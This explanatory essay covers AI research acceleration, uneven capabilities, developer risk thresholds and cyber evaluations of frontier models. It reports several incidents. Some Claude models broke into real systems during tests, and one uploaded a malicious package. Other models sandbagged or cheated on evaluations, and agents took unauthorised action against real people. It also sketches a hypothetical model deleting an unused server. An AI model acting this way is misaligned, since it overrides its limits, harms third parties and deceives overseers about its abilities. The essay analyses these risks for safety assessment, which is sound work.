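There may have been some acceleration even though the finding was "no significant acceleration". DeepMind tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This is about 30 per cent faster, but the data are too noisy to rule out chance. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. The overall judgement also drew on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

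Google's leaders have sounded more enthusiastic. In October, co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was getting onto a path of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind called this a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

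The remarks and the report may both be right. Kavukcuoglu spoke some weeks after the report came out, and AI can help build its successors without making each generation arrive sooner. Similarly, programmers have long used one version of a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, to build the next. But an interview is much weaker evidence of acceleration than a measured trend.

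Measurements at Anthropic suggest a larger effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks and analysis used, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

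DeepMind's 30 per cent lies within that range, so the two companies' results differ less than their headlines suggest. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's staff report much bigger gains than the overall trend shows. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If they are right and the pace of progress has only doubled, Amdahl's law gives a p of about 0.55. The other 45 per cent of the original time would have gone on work that faster staff can't speed up, perhaps including long training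 runs, and that work would now take up about nine tenths of the total. Alternatively, the staff may be overestimating their gains or spending some of the extra effort on less useful work.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeed alone at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involve launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's researchers still play a central part, which is consistent with the harder tasks being bottlenecks.

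### Can bottlenecks be automated too?

Amdahl's law treats p, the share of the work that is sped up, as fixed, but companies have a strong incentive to raise it. Once coding is fast and review is slow, they will put more effort into automating review. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and s, the speed-up on that share, stays at 100, the overall speed-up goes from about 9 to about 50, so automating most of the remaining slow work can add more to the speed-up than all the earlier automation did.

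Agents are getting better at longer tasks. OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October.

A shortage of computing power is harder to automate away, because a training run takes time on real chips. Morris and colleagues suggest that an AI that was very good at scheduling experiments and making programs efficient could still ease the shortage by letting researchers do more with the same hardware. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent. This suggests that computing power is not the only thing limiting them.

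AI could also avoid a bottleneck by working differently. Experienced researchers save effort by guessing which ideas are promising. An AI with poor judgement might make up for it by testing hundreds of ideas, much as early chess programs beat players with better intuition by examining far more moves. But testing more ideas takes more computing power, so an AI that got around its poor judgement this way could make a shortage of computing power worse.

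METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR saying that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious. It says recursive self-improvement isn't here yet and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

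Even very fast research might leave some gaps in a model's skills. METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks, and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. An AI research team that got twice as good at improving a model's mathematics and coding scores might not improve its ability to negotiate at all. Such research would close gaps that researchers can measure and could make the model's skills more uneven overall.

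### Skill without judgement

Some missing skills make an AI more dangerous. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend that is powerful and obedient but understands little. Their example is a model with extraordinary ability in coding or science but a poor grasp of its surroundings. It might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the side effects of its actions.

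Suppose a company asks such a model to cut the cost of its computer network. The model finds a server that nobody has used for months and deletes everything on it. A less skilled model couldn't have gained access, and one with better judgement would have first asked whether the server held the only backup.

People can make this problem worse by trusting the model too much. Someone who has watched a model solve a research problem in mathematics may assume it is at least competent at easier tasks. Morris and colleagues warn that users may judge a system's weakest abilities by its strongest, and so rely on it where they shouldn't. They also give the example of a model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts. Its errors would do less harm if it were less persuasive.

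At first sight, some incidents in 2026 look like the Golem Problem. In four cases that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

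In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that it reflected a fault in what the models were trying to do or cared about, and was not only a mistake.

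The same events could come from a missing skill. A model might be bad at telling a real network from a simulated one, especially after its developer has said the network is simulated. A person given the same false assurance might also explain away some odd details. If so, better information or better judgement would have prevented the break-ins.

They could also come from the model's motives. A model that cared mainly about finishing the task would have a reason to dismiss any evidence that it ought to stop. A third explanation is that the model was careless. It could have worked out that the systems were real, but didn't take as much care as the stakes called for. This is more a problem of motive than of skill, because the model had the ability and didn't use it.

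Researchers could test these explanations by giving another copy of the model the same evidence and asking only whether the network is real. If the copy usually answers correctly, the original failure was probably not due to a lack of skill. The direction of the errors would also help, because a model that is merely bad at the judgement should sometimes mistake simulations for real systems, while one with the wrong motive should err mostly in whichever direction lets it carry on.

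The models didn't hide what they did, which is evidence against their having known it was wrong and feared discovery. That doesn't show whether they had poor judgement or were reckless, since they would have had nothing to hide in either case. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence rather than missed it, which favours recklessness. But the developer had told them something false, so these cases are a poor test of how they would behave if told the truth.

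Better judgement would prevent accidents caused by a missing skill. But if the model's goals were at fault, better judgement might only help the model pursue those goals more effectively, including through long-range planning that its weaknesses had previously prevented.

### When safety work falls behind

It may be as dangerous for AI to lack skills that defenders need as to have skills that attackers can use. Toner's two examples of work that people hope AI will do are AI safety research and defence against biological and cyber attacks. If AI improved evenly, developers could wait until it was good at everything and then use it for this work, but if its abilities stay uneven, the dangerous ones may arrive first.

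Reinforcement learning may improve a model's coding faster than its ability to do safety research, because the results of safety research are hard to check. Finding out whether a model will behave well in a new situation may take months and still leave room for doubt.

Suppose AI can speed up 90 per cent of the work of making models more capable but only half of the work of making them safe, in both cases by a factor of 100. By Amdahl's law, capability research would then go about nine times faster and safety research only about twice as fast.

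More people could narrow the difference. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, as it hired new researchers and moved others over from other work. The rise sped up after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the example, the same increase would raise two years' progress to about three and a half, if output grew in proportion to time spent.

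Defence often includes slow physical or organisational steps that attack does not. An AI may find a flaw in a program and write a repair within an hour, but thousands of hospitals and businesses then have to install it. A new vaccine needs trials and factories. Morris and colleagues worry that an unexpected jump in AI's ability to find software flaws could put power grids or banks at risk before their defences caught up.

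However, much of the same skill helps defenders too. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the program, and the company can look first. Defenders also have better access to their own code and records. Whether they keep up depends more on how quickly they can deploy fixes than on who has the more capable model.

Toner advises pushing safety research and defence forward now, in the hope that AI becomes good at them. Toner also sees a benefit in AI's abilities staying uneven. While AI has weaknesses that people can make up for, teams of people and AI may outperform AI alone, which gives people a reason to stay involved. That would favour AI control, in which people use other AI systems to monitor and restrict a model they don't fully trust.

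### Harm from a few strong skills

An AI could do great harm without being good at most things. Suppose a person has four of the five skills that a harmful plan needs and no way to learn the fifth. An AI that supplies the missing skill 90 per cent of the time raises that person's chance of success from zero to 90 per cent, even if the AI has none of the other four skills.

A person trying to misuse an AI may have what it lacks, such as a long-range plan and the ability to act physically, and the AI may have skills the person lacks. Neither one's weaknesses then protect anyone, and the danger depends on whether the AI will help. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that is strong at cyberattacks but has little resistance to jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Because the model can't refuse reliably, anyone who knows the trick can use its other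 strengths.

Several AI systems could combine in the same way. If one model writes excellent code but can't persuade anyone, an agent can call a second model for the persuasion. Developers who test each model separately may find that neither could carry out the whole plan alone. Combining them also takes some skill, because an agent has to divide up the work and notice when a part has gone wrong.

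Isolated strengths probably do little without a minimum of other skills. Morris and colleagues think that even a model that is brilliant at mathematics needs some memory and planning ability to have much effect. Above that minimum, they expect that AI with a few very strong skills could transform parts of society long before any system matches people at everything. The AI needs less memory and planning ability of its own if a person does some of the remembering and planning.

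## What does the answer change in how AI risk is assessed?

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release can measure its overall ability, test each dangerous skill separately, or do both. The right balance depends on how evenly AI's abilities develop and how quickly its weaker abilities catch up.

If ability is general, or an AI can soon fill its gaps, a measure of overall ability gives useful warning of danger. A model that scores far above its predecessors is then probably more dangerous in many ways, including some that nobody has tested. Finding that it lacks one dangerous skill offers little reassurance, because it may soon acquire that skill.

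If AI abilities stay uneven, an average score can hide a very high score on one task. Suppose a developer averages a model's scores on 20 tests and plans to add safeguards when the average reaches 55. The current model scores 50 on every test. Its successor scores 90 on hacking and 50 on everything else, so its average is only 52 and the developer adds no safeguards. Assessing hacking separately would have revealed the change, but only if the developer had included a test for it.

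Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can score low on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills.

### Thresholds in company policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly assess danger one ability at a time. Their policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of a named dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop.

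The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open unprecedented ones.

The consequences of High capability depend on the area. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the framework's second version, High capability in biology or chemistry calls for tighter security and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. High capability in cybersecurity probably also calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability.

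A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this threshold.

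None of OpenAI's three areas is general ability. The company studies some broader abilities, such as working alone for long periods, but it was still developing tests for them when it rewrote the framework. It deals with persuasion outside the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon;
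- replacing the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds;
- having enough access, independence and capacity for deception to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- automating research in important fields, which for now means AI research.

The list has no separate entry for cyberattacks, although Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because the model was so good at hacking. A company can act on a danger its policy doesn't list, but only if it notices the danger.

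Anthropic's research threshold comes closest to a test of general ability. Anthropic reasons that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI's overall capabilities were improving twice as fast as before and automation was plausibly a substantial cause.

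METR estimated in October that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. That is close to this second condition, but the estimate's range is too wide to show whether Anthropic has met it.

According to Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, all three companies have policies of checking for peaks in abilities such as hacking and helping to make weapons. DeepMind also checks whether AI is speeding up its own research, as it did in its October report on Gemini 4 Argon.

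### What an inability argument needs

If a model falls short of a threshold, its developer can make an inability argument, which says that the model is safe in some respect because it lacks a skill that the harm requires. In November 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber skills, as one part of a wider case for its safety. Anthropic's policy also allows for such arguments. The company expects that when sabotage first becomes plausible, the case that a model is safe in this respect may rely heavily on what the model can't do.

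The argument depends on the quality of the test. AISI's Cooling Tower test simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The failure was therefore poor evidence about its skill at attacking industrial equipment. If a test requires several skills in order, failing an early step doesn't show whether a model has the skills needed later.

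Testers also need to make enough attempts. If a model has a chance p of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker who can try 100 times is almost certain to succeed, unless the early failures alert the defenders.

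Testers may not bring out a model's full ability. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and the model's performance was still rising at that limit, so a criminal with a larger budget might get better results. Anthropic's (2026) public log of policy changes includes an admission from October 2024 that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or using the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

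A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting this. Models can cheat on tests too, and in July AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so it is less of a problem for an argument that relies on a model's failures.

Users may be able to add capabilities that a model lacks. In October AISI studied protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can control who retrains it, though users may still connect it to tools. The same test scores can therefore support an inability argument for a closed model but not for an open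 one.

### How long a failed test stays informative

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, released under the same name, had solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The April failure was therefore out of date within about a month.

AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, using the time a human expert would take. If this length doubles every d months, the time until models can handle a longer task is about

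d × log₂(length of the task / length models can handle now)

AISI estimated the doubling time d at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A harmful task four times as long as models can currently manage is two doublings away, so this revision cuts the expected warning from 16 months to about 9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed much better than the faster trend predicted.

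In an early version of its policy, Anthropic tried to deal with this by requiring a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. It later conceded that it couldn't confidently predict with its methods how large such a margin needed to be.

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said this conclusion took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Under that commitment, greater overall capability triggers a closer look whether or not a model crosses the research threshold.

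A developer's argument about its own model doesn't cover its competitors' models. AISI found in July that leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a shorter lag than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. It warned that the newer figure might not hold for the latest jumps in ability.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

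To break into software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, for instance by working out which input will make the program run the attacker's code. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on each skill separately.

One index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because some of the published scores came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several tests, which hid the difference between them.

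The evidence on finding software flaws was less clear, because no benchmark for it was hard enough. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. In April the total was 142 per cent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 per cent above. But Anthropic was giving organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their software with the model, so they may have found more flaws because they searched more.

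Mythos Preview found much less in curl, a heavily audited code library that developers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. It reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage is probably more that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

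A single cyber score would have hidden the difference between the two skills, which matters for how defenders respond. If AI gets better at exploiting known flaws, organisations need to install security updates faster. If it gets better at finding unknown flaws, they also need to look for them in their own software before attackers do.

### A network that was supposed to hold out

AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. A security firm helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI had planted a route for the attacker in its earlier networks but left none in this one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity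 test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would beat it.

AISI published the results on 1 December. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short.

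Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started with access to the network but no login details. Their only guidance was the goal of recovering the hash of an administrator's password. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

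This was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and although the network had automated protection, no security team was watching for intruders. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest updates. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. But the models had no internet access, and a bigger budget or human help might have improved their results.

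The test network had no defenders, so the Astra models' success doesn't show that they could beat a company with a good security team. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even under these easy conditions, so it would very probably have failed against the same network with defenders. This supports a fairly strong inability argument for Sol under the budget AISI allowed, but GPT-6 Astra replaced Sol within months.

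Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks on their own. Haigh advises organisations to assume that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is out of date. Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level during 2027.

### Tracking the floor and the peaks

Morris and colleagues propose that developers track both the floor of a model's general ability and its peaks in particular skills. A sudden peak may surprise developers who watch only the floor, while those who watch only the peaks may not notice that a model is gaining the broad competence it needs to turn one strong skill into a workable plan. Morris and colleagues also claim that a rising floor makes dangerous peaks more likely, because specialised skills build on general ability.

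They argue for this claim without testing it, but the cyber results give it some support. Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, which suggests that the skill came from more general improvements. The company's index of general capability had also been rising roughly 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one divides the trend. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took GPT-5.5's strong results as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, though this may be because developers work on many skills at once.

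But this evidence reflects a model's average ability and related skills more than its floor. Hacking relies heavily on programming, one of AI's strongest areas, so it can improve while the weakest skills stay weak. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy every time, yet in a November test it couldn't get any laundry into a simulated washing machine. If physical work counts, the floor was still very low when the model became this good at hacking.

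If physical work doesn't count, someone has to decide which tasks do. Adding a test can lower a model's minimum score but can never raise it, so developers can compare minimum scores over time only if they keep the list of tests fixed.

Researchers could test the claim by recording each new model's floor, average score and programming score, then checking which best predicts the dangerous skills of the developer's next model. If including the floor doesn't improve a prediction based on the programming score, the floor is a poor early warning for hacking. It might still help predict whether a model can carry out a long plan that needs many skills.

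### Capability has no natural unit

Developers need a scale to track a floor or a peak over time. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but a forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing scale measures how much better one model is than another. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30, but nobody knows whether going from 40 to 50 per cent on a benchmark takes as much extra ability as going from 80 to 90.

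Combining benchmarks doesn't solve this. Epoch AI's general index is based on the assumption that scores rise along a similar S-shaped curve on every benchmark, and this assumption partly determines the distances between models. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models could complete. Steady progress of ten points a year would therefore be linear growth on the index but roughly fourfold annual growth in task length.

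GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show the same problem. On Zero Energy, Sol's success rate was zero and Astra's was 100 per cent. On a set of 226 hacking challenges, Sol solved 34 (15 per cent) and Astra solved 86 (38 per cent), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra is clearly better on both tests, but the size of its lead depends on the test.

Developers can partly avoid the problem by setting thresholds in terms of what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended system without help, which can be checked without a scale. Measuring progress in units of time also helps. Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year, and Epoch AI measured Mythos Preview's lead in months. Both measures still depend on how one extends the earlier trend, because a trend that is straight on one scale may curve on another.

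### The cost of testing every skill

Running a test can be cheap. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. Designing a good test costs much more, and models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. If every test took five months to build, one team would need more than eight years to cover 20 dangerous skills, and many of the tests would be out of date before the team finished.

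Testing can also cause harm. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

Developers can save money by running cheap, broad tests on every new version and using the results to decide when to run expensive ones. For example, a big improvement in programming could trigger a full hacking test. This would miss a dangerous skill that improved without changing the scores on the cheap tests, so developers would still need to run some expensive tests on a fixed schedule. AISI has also released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, which leaves more computing power for uncertain results.

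Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This schedule suits gaps in an AI's skills that last for months. It would be too slow for an AI that could learn a dangerous skill in days, because the AI might do so between reports without its developer releasing anything new.

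To prepare for such an AI, testers would have to measure how fast it learns harmless skills it lacks. Failure after a week of practice with tools is much better evidence of a lasting gap than a single failure on the first day.

The table shows which choices would make sense under three assumptions about how long gaps last. A failed test here means the model could not do the dangerous task. The right column may depend on the skill, since an AI might learn to exploit a new kind of software in days but take years to become good at laboratory work.

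| Choice | Gaps close within days | Gaps close within months to years | Gaps persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to test | Overall ability, and how fast the model learns unfamiliar skills with tools and time to practise | Overall ability, each dangerous skill, and skill at AI research | Each dangerous skill, especially any that every route to a harm requires |
| How often | Before release, then continuously while the model can practise or retrain | At each new version, and every few months in between | At each new version |
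| Weight of a failed test | Very little, unless the model also fails after practising | Moderate for a few months, if testers tried hard to bring the skill out | Substantial, if testers tried hard and users can't add the skill |
| When to retest | After any chance to practise, or any new tool or computing power | After a jump in overall ability or a related skill, or when users get bigger budgets or better tools | After retraining aimed at the skill, or when a new tool could replace it |
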